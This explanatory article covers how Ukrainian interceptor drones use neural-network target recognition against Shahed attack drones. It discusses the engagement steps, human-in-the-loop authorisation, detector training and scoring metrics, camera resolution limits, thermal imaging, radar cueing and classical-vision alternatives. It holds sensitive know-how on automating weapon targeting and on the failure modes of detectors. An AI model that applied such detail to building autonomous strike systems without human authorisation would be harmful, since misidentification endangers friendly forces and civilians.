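# Machine-learning target recognition in interceptor drones: field training data, data sharing with partner countries, and the human decision to strike

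## What does an interceptor drone do, and which steps can software take over?

An interceptor drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that destroys another drone in flight by colliding with it or setting off an explosive charge. Ukraine developed these drones during its war with Russia, at first by using cheap strike drones against aircraft instead of ground targets. A human pilot flies most interceptors using live video from an onboard camera. Since late 2025, some models have also carried a neural network, a program trained on many example images to find the target in the video, and software that steers the interceptor through the last part of the chase.

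The most important drone for interceptors to stop over Ukrainian cities is the Shahed type, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes. Russia imported the first ones in 2022 and now builds thousands a month, some with jet engines.

### Cheap attackers and expensive missiles

Defence24's *Race for the skies* counts about 2,800 Shahed launches against Ukraine in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia sent more than 1,900 attack drones and decoys, 1,126 of them jet-powered, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. A typical raid now opens with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys, which saturate the air defences before cruise missiles follow, according to analysis by Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defence think-tank, in Breaking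 Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026).

Missiles can stop a Shahed, but they can cost far more than the drone. SlashGear's *Ukraine's New Fleet Of Interceptor Drones Are Impressive* gives $4 million as the price of one missile for the American Patriot system. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think-tank, estimated the production cost of a Russian-built Shahed at $35,000, according to Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026). The trade outlet DroneXL, drawing on a report in The Economist, gives a range of $20,000 to $70,000. Manufacturers told Reuters that an interceptor drone costs several thousand dollars and the cheapest less than $1,500. Another DroneXL article (2026) puts the P1-SUN, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, at around $1,000.

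These prices cover only the airframes. Taras Tymochko, a consultant at the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, which equips interceptor crews, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025) that crews also need vehicles, communications, generators and training. He divided the cost of all the equipment the charity had handed over by the number of drones its recipients had shot down, and got about $5,870 per kill. He calls the figure very rough, and it covers slow reconnaissance drones, which are easier to shoot down than Shaheds. It is still nearly 700 times less than the cost of one Patriot missile. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council claims a much smaller advantage, saying that downing a Shahed with an interceptor costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile. The two estimates can both be right if the council is comparing interceptors with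 missiles cheaper than the Patriot, or counting more of the costs.

Soldiers disagree about how much to spend on shooting down a drone. An officer of the 25th Airborne Brigade told The Economist that there is little point in shooting down every drone if the interceptor costs more than the target. Borys, a crew commander, told Reuters he would use fifty interceptors on one Shahed because it may destroy something far more valuable. For a single Shahed, Borys is probably right to weigh the cost of the interceptors against the damage they prevent, but the officer's rule makes more sense for an army that has to shoot down drones every night.

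Besides the cost, Patriot stocks are dwindling, and Bronk found that regular F-16 sorties against drones use up flying hours faster than Ukraine can sustain.

### The engagement sequence

An engagement begins with detection, followed by target selection, authorisation, launch, approach, recognition, tracking and the strike. In a manual interception, a pilot who flies by video and a navigator who directs the pilot towards the target do most of the work. Bower and Martire (2026), two US soldiers who took the five-day P1-SUN course in Ukraine, write in *Interceptor Training and Employment* that the navigator should ideally be more experienced than the pilot.

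*Detection* was the first step that machines took over. A small radar shows the crew a target's position and altitude as a dot on a screen. Early crews had no such equipment. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Blinding the Russians' eyes in the skies* (2024), a member of the Signum drone unit recalls that the crew listened for a reconnaissance drone, searched the sky for it and launched a drone they kept ready in the yard. They failed 15 to 20 times because they reacted too late or the navigator could not explain to the pilot where the target was. Their results improved within weeks once they had equipment that picks up the radio emissions of enemy drones.

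*Target selection* means choosing one of the dots. The crew has only a few minutes between a Shahed appearing on its radar and flying out of range, so it can lose its chance to intercept if it chooses poorly. A person still makes this choice in the most automated system Ukraine has publicly described so far.

*Authorisation* is a permission and takes no flying skill. It is hardly noticeable as a separate step when a pilot flies by hand, because the pilot holds the controls to the end and can break off at any moment, but it becomes noticeable once software does the flying. A program could treat every radar track as approved, and only a rule prevents this. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) republishes a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, who calls human confirmation an ethical limitation and no longer a technological one, but adds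 that telling friendly forces from enemy ones remains a major challenge.

To *launch* an interceptor manually, a crew sets up its control station, readies the drone and takes off. SkyFall told Varenikova that it is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically after a radar detects an attack.

The *approach* is the long middle part. The navigator follows a map on a tablet and directs the pilot from point to point. On the course that Bower and Martire attended, students flew loops of about 6.5 miles and stayed in the air for 10 to 15 minutes. Software can take over this work, but manufacturers disagree about whether it should. The Strila, a joint product of Quantum Systems and WIY Drones, navigates by itself to the threat area, where a human takes control. With the Merops, from a company that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded, a pilot brings the drone within sight of the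 target, and it then engages autonomously.

Many manual interceptions fail at *recognition*, the step of finding the target in the camera picture. Radar brings the interceptor near the Shahed, but someone then has to see it. The Signum operator describes learning to spot a white speck against a forest from high above. Borys recalled a night of ten launches when his crew found no Shaheds. A neural network can mark the target on the pilot's screen, and in a SkyFall demonstration that Varenikova attended, it did so long before the pilot could have. Whether it helps in bad weather is less clear, because the network can find only what the camera picks up. Mykhailo Fedorov, the Ukrainian defence minister, hopes automated guidance will help in such conditions, but Bower and Martire call such systems highly susceptible to environmental factors.

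In *tracking*, the pilot keeps the target in view and continuously corrects the course. Software can follow the target from frame to frame and steer towards it. In the *strike*, the drone either collides with the target or explodes when the pilot presses a button. Tymochko says that at Shahed speeds the pilot has to know exactly when to detonate, and that for even faster targets it would be best to automate the whole process.

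Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Next-generation interceptors* that a new Ukrainian system automates 95% of the cycle from launch to destruction. The operator selects a target and gives the command, and the system guides the drone, identifies the target, tracks it and strikes. The ministry does not explain what it counted to get the percentage. Counting seconds, control inputs or steps would each give a different number, so the list of steps is more informative than the figure.

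### Detection, classification, identification and lock-on

News reports tend to use "recognition" for four different things. *Detection* is locating an object in the interceptor's camera image. *Classification* is determining its type, such as a Shahed, a decoy or a bird. *Identification* is determining whose it is and whether it is hostile. *Lock-on* means that software has selected the object and is following it from frame to frame.

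A system can do well at one of these steps and badly at another. For example, software that mistakes a bird for a drone can still lock on to the bird and follow it precisely. Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* reports that SkyFall's newest interceptor "locks onto targets at distances of up to 1 kilometer". That figure is the range at which the interceptor can hold a target, and it doesn't measure how often the target is the right one.

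Classifying an aircraft by type does not establish whose it is, and confusing the two can get people killed. A Shahed is easier to recognise as hostile because it has a distinctive triangular wing and comes from the direction of Russian launch sites. But Ukrainian aircraft fly in the same airspace, and a camera image does not reliably show which side an aircraft belongs to. Tymochko confirmed in 2025 that friendly-fire incidents happen among interceptor units, and the only remedy he named was communication with neighbouring units. Bower and Martire also list identifying friendly forces as a difficult problem, especially where several crews cover the same area. When the ministry writes that its system "autonomously identifies the enemy UAV", it most likely means that the software classifies the object, and that the operator selecting it relies on what they already know to judge it hostile.

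### Human in, on and out of the loop

These three terms describe what a person must or can do before a weapon strikes. The example that follows involves one interceptor on its stand and one Shahed on the radar.

With a human in the loop, the software may fly the whole approach and keep its lock on the Shahed, but the interceptor cannot strike until a person has approved that engagement. Under this definition, the operator can approve the attack before launch, having seen only a radar dot, or in the last seconds, when the Shahed fills the screen.

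With a human on the loop, the interceptor launches, finds the Shahed and strikes it by itself, while a person watches and can call off the strike. If the supervisor does nothing, the interceptor destroys the Shahed, whereas under the first arrangement it would not.

With the human out of the loop, the interceptor does the same and nobody approves the strike or is able to stop it.

Losing the radio link can move a system from one category to another. Defence24 reports that Ukraine is developing onboard modules that let a drone continue its mission after losing the link. A supervised interceptor would then be unsupervised for the rest of the flight. If a person approved the attack at the start, the engagement still counts as human in the loop, though that person can no longer call it off.

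### From ramming by eye to automated pursuit

The first known downing of a fixed-wing drone by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its pilot flies using live onboard video, was in February 2024. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian military shot down a Russian UAV with an FPV drone* reports that a Ukrainian pilot hit a Russian strike drone on the second pass near Krynky, in the Kherson region. The claim rests on the unit's own video. Charter 97's *First Time In The World* relays the same footage, so it is not independent confirmation. In April 2024 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, opened a competition for purpose-built interceptors that could reach targets flying at up to 150 km/h. According to European Security & Defence, FPV drones brought down Orlan and ZALA reconnaissance drones the following month.

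Interceptors took longer to succeed against Shaheds. According to Tymochko, the first interceptor to destroy one did so in early 2025 but was useless four months later, because Russia had raised the Shahed's speed from 170 to more than 200 km/h. Varenikova dates the wide deployment of piloted interceptors to August 2025, and other reports support that date if it means wide deployment rather than first use. In June 2025 officials already credited one unit with downing 33 drones in a single night, but *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?* (Kunyzkyj, 2025) was still describing a build-up of production and training at that time.

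The usual starting date for AI-assisted strikes, November 2025, is less well supported. It comes from SkyFall, which claims dozens of such strikes on Shahed-type drones since that month, among thousands of interceptions. Quwa reports that SkyFall's interceptors entered combat only in late 2025, so the date may just reflect when one company's product arrived. Tymochko was already reporting in June 2025 that crews increasingly used automated aids to find targets. It is therefore safe to say that one manufacturer had begun by November 2025, but doubtful that the practice started then.

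The combat test of the largely automated system became public on 8 June 2026, when Euromaidan Press published *One click from operator* (2026). According to DroneXL, the system's maker is a start-up called MaXon, and a special-purpose unit in the Kharkiv region made the first confirmed interceptions that same day. A year earlier, Tymochko had said that automatic launch, target acquisition and engagement all existed, but as separate products from different companies.

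### The shortage of pilots

Crews sometimes had no interceptors to launch during attacks in 2025, but supplies had improved by March 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones*. United24 Media puts interceptor production in early January 2026 at 1,500 a day, and Just Security puts it at up to 1,000. With about a thousand crews, the lower rate comes to one new interceptor per crew per day, which is adequate but leaves little to spare for a crew that can use ten in a night.

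Skilled pilots are harder to produce than interceptors. SkyFall's head of autonomy told Varenikova that his company could build 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough pilots was the bigger challenge. He sells automation, so he has a reason to think so. But Tymochko, whose foundation buys equipment and makes none, had named training as the biggest challenge a year earlier, citing the small number of training centres and the time experienced units lost for their own interceptions when they taught newcomers. In Bower and Martire's class of 30 to 40 students, most had just finished a three-week course on another FPV drone, yet nearly half the class failed the obstacle course they had to fly before interceptor training began. This was a single class, and each student had two attempts and no warm-up, but the test covered only basic control of the aircraft, which the rest of the training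 builds on.

Ukraine is addressing the pilot shortage in several ways. It trains volunteers, among them a neurologist and a graphic designer. *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a free simulator now includes two interceptor models. Some of the best pilots fly over the internet and switch between regions as the attack moves, which lets them cover more areas without any neural network. Automation could help more than any of these measures, because it could let one pilot oversee several interceptions. When Varenikova reported in June 2026, each pilot still handled one mission at a time.

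Bower and Martire draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. They want armies to train crews first and add object detection and automatic guidance later. In April 2026 they called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality", given the radars, cameras and computing it needs. MaXon's test two months later weakens the operational claim, at least for one unit in one region. The economic claim is harder to settle. DroneXL gives MaXon's price as roughly $3,500, which is more than three times the price of a P1-SUN but a tenth of the estimated price of a Shahed. Neither MaXon's price nor the P1-SUN's includes the radar.

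Jet engines strengthen the case for automation because they make Shaheds faster, and adding pilots cannot make up for the lost time. A Shahed at 400 km/h crosses the same radar coverage in half the time of one at 200 km/h, which shortens the few minutes a crew has to choose, launch, search and steer.

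## How does a neural network recognise a drone in a camera image?

A target-recognition network takes one image from the interceptor's camera and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Other software compares these boxes with those from earlier images and selects the object for the interceptor to follow. Makers of combat interceptors have published little about their networks, so academic experiments are the best public guide to how the systems probably work and where they fail.

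### From one frame to lock-on

A camera image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high has 921,600 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The network performs a long series of multiplications and additions on these numbers. Its first layers detect simple patterns, such as an edge between light and dark, and later layers combine the edges into outlines and the outlines into objects. These patterns come from training rather than being written by hand. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by.

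For each object it finds, an object detector outputs a box (four numbers for its position and size), a class label such as "drone" or "bird", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which computes all the boxes in one pass over the image. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) found that YOLO networks dominate published work on detecting drones with thermal cameras. Two-stage detectors first mark regions that might contain something and then examine each one, which usually takes longer.

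A detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one drone, and a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score. The software then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the box is right nine times out of ten, nor does it show whose drone it is. Scores also change with the light. Sample images in *A2A-UAV* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) show a detector giving drones scores of 0.91 to 1.00 by day and 0.76 to 0.98 by night. A threshold of 0.9 would keep all the daytime detections but could lose some of the night ones.

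Software can use a lower threshold if it also checks each box against earlier frames. *Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone built at Drexel University that places itself in the path of an intruding drone. Its software uses the target's recent movement to predict where it should appear next. The software keeps a weak detection close to that spot, because it is probably the target, and rejects one that would require a sudden jump. In a sequence of 1,827 frames, the detector alone produced 1,195 detections, 30 of them false. The check for jumps removed all 30 but also removed one correct detection.

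Lock-on begins when the software selects one of these tracks to follow. It must then keep following the target through frames in which the detector finds nothing. *Utilizing a Quadcopter For Air-to-Air Interception of a Loitering Munition*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, combines a detector with a tracker, which follows the target from one frame to the next, and a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the target's position and velocity. This estimate allows the pursuit to continue through short gaps in detection.

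### Training as the reduction of error

An untrained network draws meaningless boxes. To train it, a developer gives it an annotated frame, on which a person has already drawn and labelled the correct box, and a program calculates how far the output is from the annotation. The result is a single number, the error. It rises if a box is in the wrong place, has the wrong label or gets a high score where there is no drone. The program then works out how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

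new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

The program repeats this for every frame, then starts again from the first. Lenhard and colleagues tested networks with 3.2 million to 43.7 million weights and ran each one through its training images 300 times.

When developers have few images of the target, they usually take a network already trained on other objects and retrain it on the new target. The earlier training means that the network's early layers handle edges and outlines well. Yousuf and colleagues first trained their detector on 184,400 images from four public collections, then made ten passes through 3,494 of their own images of the one small drone they meant to block.

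A network can lower its error by memorising the training images, so a good score on those images is weak evidence that it can recognise drones in new ones. Developers therefore hold some images back for testing. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random puts near-copies of training images in the test set. Liang and colleagues avoided this by keeping each recording within a single set, with 68 groups of recordings for training, 15 for tuning and 26 for the final test. *LRDDv3* (Peterson, Mayers and colleagues, 2026) kept only five frames from each second of video, which gave fewer but more varied images.

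### How researchers score a detector

Every box that a detector draws is either a true positive (TP), which marks a real drone, or a false positive (FP), which marks something else. A drone without a box is a false negative (FN). Two measures follow from these counts:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of drones that it finds. Among the networks that Lenhard and colleagues tested at the same confidence threshold, a smaller one had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.63, while a larger one had a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.97. For every 1,000 drones in the images, the smaller network found about 580 and raised about 340 false alarms, while the larger found about 460 and raised about 14. Which network is better depends on how harmful a missed drone is compared with a false alarm.

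To count a box as right, researchers also need a rule for how well it must fit. They use intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's box with the annotated one:

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. An error of a few pixels lowers the IoU much more for a small target than for a large one. The typical drone in the ordinary camera images of Liang and colleagues fills a box of about 18 by 18 pixels. If the detector places its box 3 pixels too far to the right and 3 too low, the two boxes share 15 × 15 = 225 pixels out of a combined 423, and the IoU drops to 0.53. The same error on a box of 100 by 100 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.89.

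Average precision (AP) combines these measures. Researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step, which raises recall and usually reduces precision, and plot one against the other. AP is the area under the resulting curve p(r), where p is precision and r is recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all N classes:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_N) ÷ N

For a network trained to detect only the class "drone", AP and mAP are the same. The number after the name is the minimum IoU for a box to count as correct, so mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.50. mAP50–95 averages the results for minimum IoUs from 0.50 to 0.95. On the test images of Liang and colleagues, the best mAP50 was 0.685 and the best mAP50–95 only 0.286, mainly because the detectors found many drones without placing the box exactly. mAP50 is probably more useful for an interceptor that is still far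 away, since a box that is three pixels off still points in nearly the right direction.

A network can have a good mAP and still miss many drones, because mAP averages over all thresholds and an interceptor in flight uses only one or two. The larger network in the comparison above had an mAP50 of 0.73 but missed 54% of the drones at the threshold the researchers chose. These misses are counted per frame, and they are not independent of each other, since a drone in front of a difficult background usually stays there for many frames. A camera that takes 30 frames a second can therefore miss a target for a whole second, which would almost never happen if the misses were independent.

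### A wingspan of five pixels

Distance decides how much the network has to work with. The number of pixels that a target covers from side to side is

pixels = image width × target width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

A Shahed has a wingspan of roughly 2.5 metres. If a camera has a 60-degree viewing angle and produces images 1,280 pixels wide, the image spans 577 metres of sky at a distance of 500 metres, so the wings cover 5 or 6 pixels. At 100 metres, the image spans 115 metres and the wings cover about 28 pixels.

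Many networks shrink the picture before processing it, because computation grows with the number of pixels. At the common input size of 640 by 640, the wingspan in this example spans about 3 pixels at 500 metres and 14 at 100 metres. Peterson and colleagues measured the effect of shrinking on their own images, filmed at 3,840 pixels across. A network that received the images at 640 pixels across reached an mAP50 of 0.543, while the same design reached 0.822 at 1,920 pixels across, with nine times as many pixels to process.

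The smallest targets are the hardest to find. In the thermal test by Lenhard and colleagues, the detector missed 71% of drones whose boxes were smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, 45% of those between 8 and 16 pixels, and 34% of those between 16 and 32. The finest grid inside a YOLO network has cells of 8 by 8 pixels, so a smaller drone can be lost within a single cell. In the shrunken picture, the example target would be at least 8 pixels wide only at about 170 metres or closer.

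But the same detector also missed 69% of drones larger than 32 pixels, probably because they made up no more than 1% of the annotations. This matters for an interceptor because its target grows through all these sizes in the image within seconds. An interceptor flying 100 km/h faster than the Shahed it is chasing takes about 14 seconds to close from 500 metres to 100. Head-on, at a combined 500 km/h, it takes less than three. Yousuf and colleagues found that their detector's confidence fell at close range, where the target's size and shape changed quickly and the image blurred.

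Identifying a drone's type takes more pixels than detecting an object. Five or six pixels in a row could be a Shahed, a decoy, a large bird or a distant aeroplane. With 28 pixels, the Shahed's triangular wing may be recognisable, depending on the angle. Most published tests from the air check only whether a drone is present. Liang and colleagues filmed 13 commercial models but merged them into one class for the camera test. They used the drones' radio signals to tell the models apart, and their best network classified 69% of the samples correctly. Lenhard and colleagues report that their detector mistook aeroplanes for drones.

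SkyFall says its newest interceptor can lock on at up to one kilometre. At that distance, a 2.5-metre wingspan covers fewer than 3 pixels on the example camera, so the claim is plausible only if the interceptor's camera has a narrower view or many more pixels. Narrowing the example camera's view to 10 degrees would put about 18 pixels on the target, but the camera would then cover only a sixth of its original angle, and a person or another system would have to point it at the target.

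### Experiments from moving aircraft

The early public collections of drone images were mostly filmed from the ground. Liang and colleagues include Drone-vs-Bird, which they date to 2019, and Anti-UAV, which they date to 2020, in this group. Drone-vs-Bird grew out of a competition to tell drones from birds, and its latest version has 77 videos. Anti-UAV added thermal video and led researchers to concentrate on following a drone after somebody had marked it in the first frame. Det-Fly, from December 2020, instead has about 13,300 images of one small drone taken from another in flight. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026) still uses Det-Fly as a test because the camera angle changes so much.

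Recognising a drone is harder when the camera is also in flight. From the ground, a drone is usually a moving spot against a still sky, but from another drone the background also moves and changes between sky, trees and buildings. *M²E-UAV* (2026) demonstrates this with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. On a fixed stand, such a camera registers little besides the moving drone, but in flight, roof edges and treelines also trigger its pixels, and the target is only a sparse cluster among them.

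Two of the 2026 datasets address this with large amounts of data. Liang and colleagues filmed 105,294 samples from a drone at three sites on a university campus, about half of them at night, and annotated every box by hand. Peterson and colleagues collected 102,532 colour images on 17 days over eight months, in sun, rain and snow. They recorded the distance to the target for nearly all the images. The distances range up to 200 metres, but most images were taken within 50 metres.

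A network trained on one collection of images performs worse on another, an effect called domain shift. Peterson and colleagues trained the same network on four collections and tested each version on Det-Fly, where the mAP50 ranged from 0.33 to 0.485. They also cite a result of 0.966 on Det-Fly for a specialised network, presumably trained on Det-Fly images. Part of the gap will come from the different networks and image sizes, but a score on images from the training collection is clearly a poor guide to performance on other collections.

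None of these collections shows a Shahed. The nearest public match in shape is MMFW-UAV, which *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025) describes as 147,417 aerial images of 12 fixed-wing drones. Zaritskyi's *Object Detection Models in Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Odesa, reports one of the few published tests on Shaheds themselves. He took up to 1,000 frames from videos of Shaheds in flight, labelled them by hand and used 78% for training. He wanted to find out whether a very cheap computer aboard an interceptor could detect the drones.

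The first of his two networks, a compact detector, scored an mAP of 0.77 on the test images, and 0.86 after he changed the training settings. The second, called FOMO, is small enough for a microcontroller and marks only the centre of an object, without drawing an exact box around it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, fell from 0.88 to 0.84 when he compressed the network for the device. The compressed version took 834 milliseconds per image. A Shahed at 200 km/h flies 46 metres in that time, so this version is too slow for a chase.

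Both of Zaritskyi's networks did poorly on distant Shaheds in front of ground, buildings or trees. The first network, but not FOMO, also mistook a triangular roof for a Shahed when the drone flew above a house of similar size in the image. His scores show that a small network can pick out a Shahed in footage similar to its training material. They are weak evidence for anything beyond that, because the dataset is small and he describes splitting it by image rather than by video, so near-identical frames may be in both the training and test sets. The 0.86 score is also too high if he chose the new settings by looking at the test score.

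Project SCOUT is the closest of these experiments to a full interception. The added training on its own target raised the mAP50 from 0.878 to 0.955, and in a 105-second flight, 92.2% of processed frames contained a valid detection. But the tests took place in a hall 20 by 40 metres, against a small, manually flown drone. The defending drone moved only sideways and up and down, at no more than 2 metres per second, while a Shahed flies at more than 50 metres per second. The result is good evidence that vision and steering can work together aboard a small drone, but it provides almost no evidence that such a drone could chase a fast one outdoors.

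Yousuf and colleagues describe an autonomous drone from 2019 as a forerunner. It processed 8 frames a second and reached 77% accuracy against targets moving at up to 1.5 metres per second. SCOUT processes 48 frames a second. Computing speed has increased much more than the difficulty of the published flight tests.

| Experiment | Images | Best score | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, drones filmed from the air, day and night | 105,294 samples | mAP50 0.685 | Tested on recordings |
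| Peterson and colleagues, drones filmed from the air, up to 200 m | 102,532 colour images | mAP50 0.822 | Tested on recordings |
| Yousuf and colleagues, one drone model in a hall | 184,400 public and 3,931 own images | mAP50 0.955 | 48 frames a second on board |
| Zaritskyi, Shaheds in video footage | Up to 1,000 frames | mAP 0.86 (compact detector), F1 0.84 (compressed FOMO) | 1.2 frames a second (compressed FOMO) |

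The scores in the table can't be used to rank the detectors because the test conditions differed. The highest score comes from a test with a single drone model in familiar surroundings, and the lowest comes from the campus flights, half of which took place in the dark.

### Daylight and thermal cameras

Most Shahed attacks come at night, between 23:00 and 06:00 according to Zaritskyi, when an ordinary camera is of limited use. The night images of Liang and colleagues make such a camera seem more useful in the dark than it is. The drones in them appear mainly as spots of light without an outline, presumably from their own lamps, which an attack drone has no reason to carry.

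A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. A Shahed with a piston engine is a warm target. Zaritskyi estimates that the air stream cools the engine's cylinder walls to between 100 and 130 °C, and that suitable cameras can detect the drone at 500 to 1,000 metres, depending on conditions. He says nobody had properly studied the heat signature of such drones, so both figures are rough.

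Thermal cameras on drones work in the dark but capture less detail, because they usually have fewer pixels, commonly 640 by 512. With the same 60-degree view, the wingspan in the earlier example would cover only about 3 pixels at 500 metres, before any shrinking of the image. A hot engine may still show up as a bright point, but a point has no shape that the network could use to classify it.

A drone can also have almost no thermal contrast with its background. Lenhard and colleagues measured how this affects detection on a collection of 238,000 thermal frames, some from rotating ground cameras and some from drones. More than half the drones in the collection were about as warm as their background, and the detector missed 65% of these, compared with 38% of the rest. It missed 22% of drones in scenes of open sky and 64% in scenes with buildings. A Shahed's engine may give it more contrast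 than the small electric drones common in public datasets, but there is little published data to test this on.

The choice of training images mattered more than the choice of network. Across seven networks trained on the same thermal images, scores at a loose IoU threshold of 0.25 ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. With one network and five different training sets, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.75. The camera model also had an effect. Two thermal cameras, one from FLIR and one from InfraTec, filmed the same flights. On the InfraTec images, a network trained on FLIR images scored 0.46 and one trained on InfraTec images scored 0.69. On the FLIR images, they scored almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.61. In one sequence, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible.

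One possible remedy is to carry both cameras, and Zaritskyi recommends using the ordinary one by day and the thermal one by night. Merging their images is harder than switching between them. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that networks that combine images often perform worse when the two cameras are of different types. The images in its test differ in resolution, shape and field of view, so the software has to warp the colour image to fit the thermal one before combining them.

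### On board or on the ground

The network can run on the interceptor or on a computer at the control station. A ground computer can be larger and use more power than one on board, and the interceptor stays cheap because it carries only a camera and a radio. But the interceptor has to send every frame to the ground by radio and receive every correction the same way.

Sending video to the ground for processing takes time and exposes the system to jamming. If the round trip adds a tenth of a second, a Shahed flying at 200 km/h moves 5.6 metres, more than twice its wingspan, before the interceptor reacts. Software can allow for this while the target flies straight, but not when it turns. If jamming cuts the link, guidance from the ground stops. Yousuf and colleagues give delay and dependence on communications as their reasons for putting everything on board. An onboard network also works on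 the original picture, before the radio link has added noise.

The network has to run on a small computer that draws on the drone's battery and adds to its weight. Yousuf and colleagues raised their speed from 22.5 to 48 frames a second, mostly by converting the network into a version tailored to the chip, with less precise numbers. The software also skips old frames to process the newest one, since knowing where the target used to be is of little use for steering. The average delay was 21 milliseconds, not counting the camera. In flight, the rate dropped to about 32 frames a second, which was still plenty at the speeds they tested.

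A smaller network can perform almost as well as a larger one. Lenhard and colleagues found that a newer YOLO model nearly matched an older one with 13% of the calculations. Given the jamming over Ukraine, such efficiency makes onboard processing the sensible choice for the final approach, while the ground station can keep the tasks that need a large antenna or a wide view. However, nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost.

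### How radar narrows the search

A camera that detects its target at a few hundred metres cannot search a region. Zaritskyi gives detection distances for a Shahed of up to 50 kilometres by radar, 1 to 5 by microphone and 0.5 to 2 by daylight or thermal camera. Radar therefore detects the target first and provides the position the interceptor needs to fly towards it and aim its camera, a step known as cueing.

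Suppose the radar gives the target's position to within 50 metres and the interceptor is 500 metres away. On the example camera, 50 metres at that distance spans about 110 pixels, so the target should lie in a square about 220 pixels wide, or 5% of the picture. The software can process that square at full resolution instead of shrinking the whole frame, which keeps the wingspan at 5 or 6 pixels. It also avoids false alarms from the other 95% of the picture. These benefits are smaller if the radar is less accurate or its report is several seconds old, because the software must then search a larger square.

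An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests how much detection accuracy falls when a drone searches without a cue. Their drone carried an ordinary camera, which the operator kept pointed at the target, and a panoramic camera that covers all directions at once. The best mAP50 on the panoramic images was 0.50, compared with 0.685 for the ordinary camera. The panoramic lens also distorts the image, so the lack of a cue accounts for only part of the difference.

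Radar also supplies distance, which a single camera cannot measure directly because a small drone nearby and a large one far away can fill the same size box in the image. In the Delft experiment, ground sensors gave the starting position, and the interceptor combined its own camera image with distances from a simulated radar. The target was also simulated, and the real interceptor flew indoors, so the test supports the method but does not show how well a radar would work in the field.

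A cue can also mislead, because if the radar has picked up a friendly drone, the camera will still find a drone at the location the radar gave. Zaritskyi suggests using the camera to check the earlier identification, but when the target covers only a few pixels, the check mostly confirms that something is there.

### Guidance without a neural network

Andreas Verbruggen, chief executive of Fiducial Defense in Delft, the Netherlands, says in Brainport Eindhoven's *Fiducial takes on drones with autonomous system* that "most solutions today use AI models, but we don't". The company began with software that measures positions from camera images for industrial inspection and moved into defence in 2025. In the interview, which also appeared in November 2025 as IO+'s *Fiducial brings frontline tested autonomy to counter drone fight*, Verbruggen gives his reasons: the system works by day and night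 without preparation, needs no retraining if an enemy drone changes its shape or speed, and runs on inexpensive computers.

The alternative to a trained network is classical computer vision, in which engineers write the rules. Such a program might look for a small region that contrasts with its surroundings and moves consistently from frame to frame, then use geometry to work out where it is heading. Fiducial has not published its rules.

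Fiducial has since taken a less absolute position. Roos (2026), in *Delft startup Fiducial raises €2M for drone autonomy without GPS or radar*, reports that the core is classical and that the company adds AI where it clearly performs better. YES!Delft's *Fiducial secures €2M seed investment to advance autonomous drone technology* likewise describes a "selective use" of AI. Roos adds that Fiducial uses a classical core because operators can reason about its behaviour under pressure and because training data for unusual situations is scarce.

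The argument about predictability is sound if it means that a geometric rule is easier to explain than a trained network. Both give the same output every time they receive the same image, but an engineer can trace the rule step by step, while nobody can easily say in advance what the network will do with a new image. The evidence on retraining is mixed. Networks' weak results on unfamiliar image collections support Fiducial, but the SCOUT detector scored 0.878 on a drone model that was missing from its original training images, and fewer than 3,500 additional images raised the score to 0.955. A team that receives fresh footage of each new Shahed version could probably keep its detector up to date.

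A program that uses classical rules to follow any small moving object needs no examples of Shaheds, but it may therefore be unable to tell a Shahed from a bird or a friendly interceptor. It would have to rely on the radar and the operator for that. Rules about movement also have to cope with the moving background that fills an event camera's output in flight. These weaknesses matter little at 500 metres, where the target covers only 5 pixels and a neural network can hardly classify it either. The network has an advantage at closer range, when the target has a visible shape.

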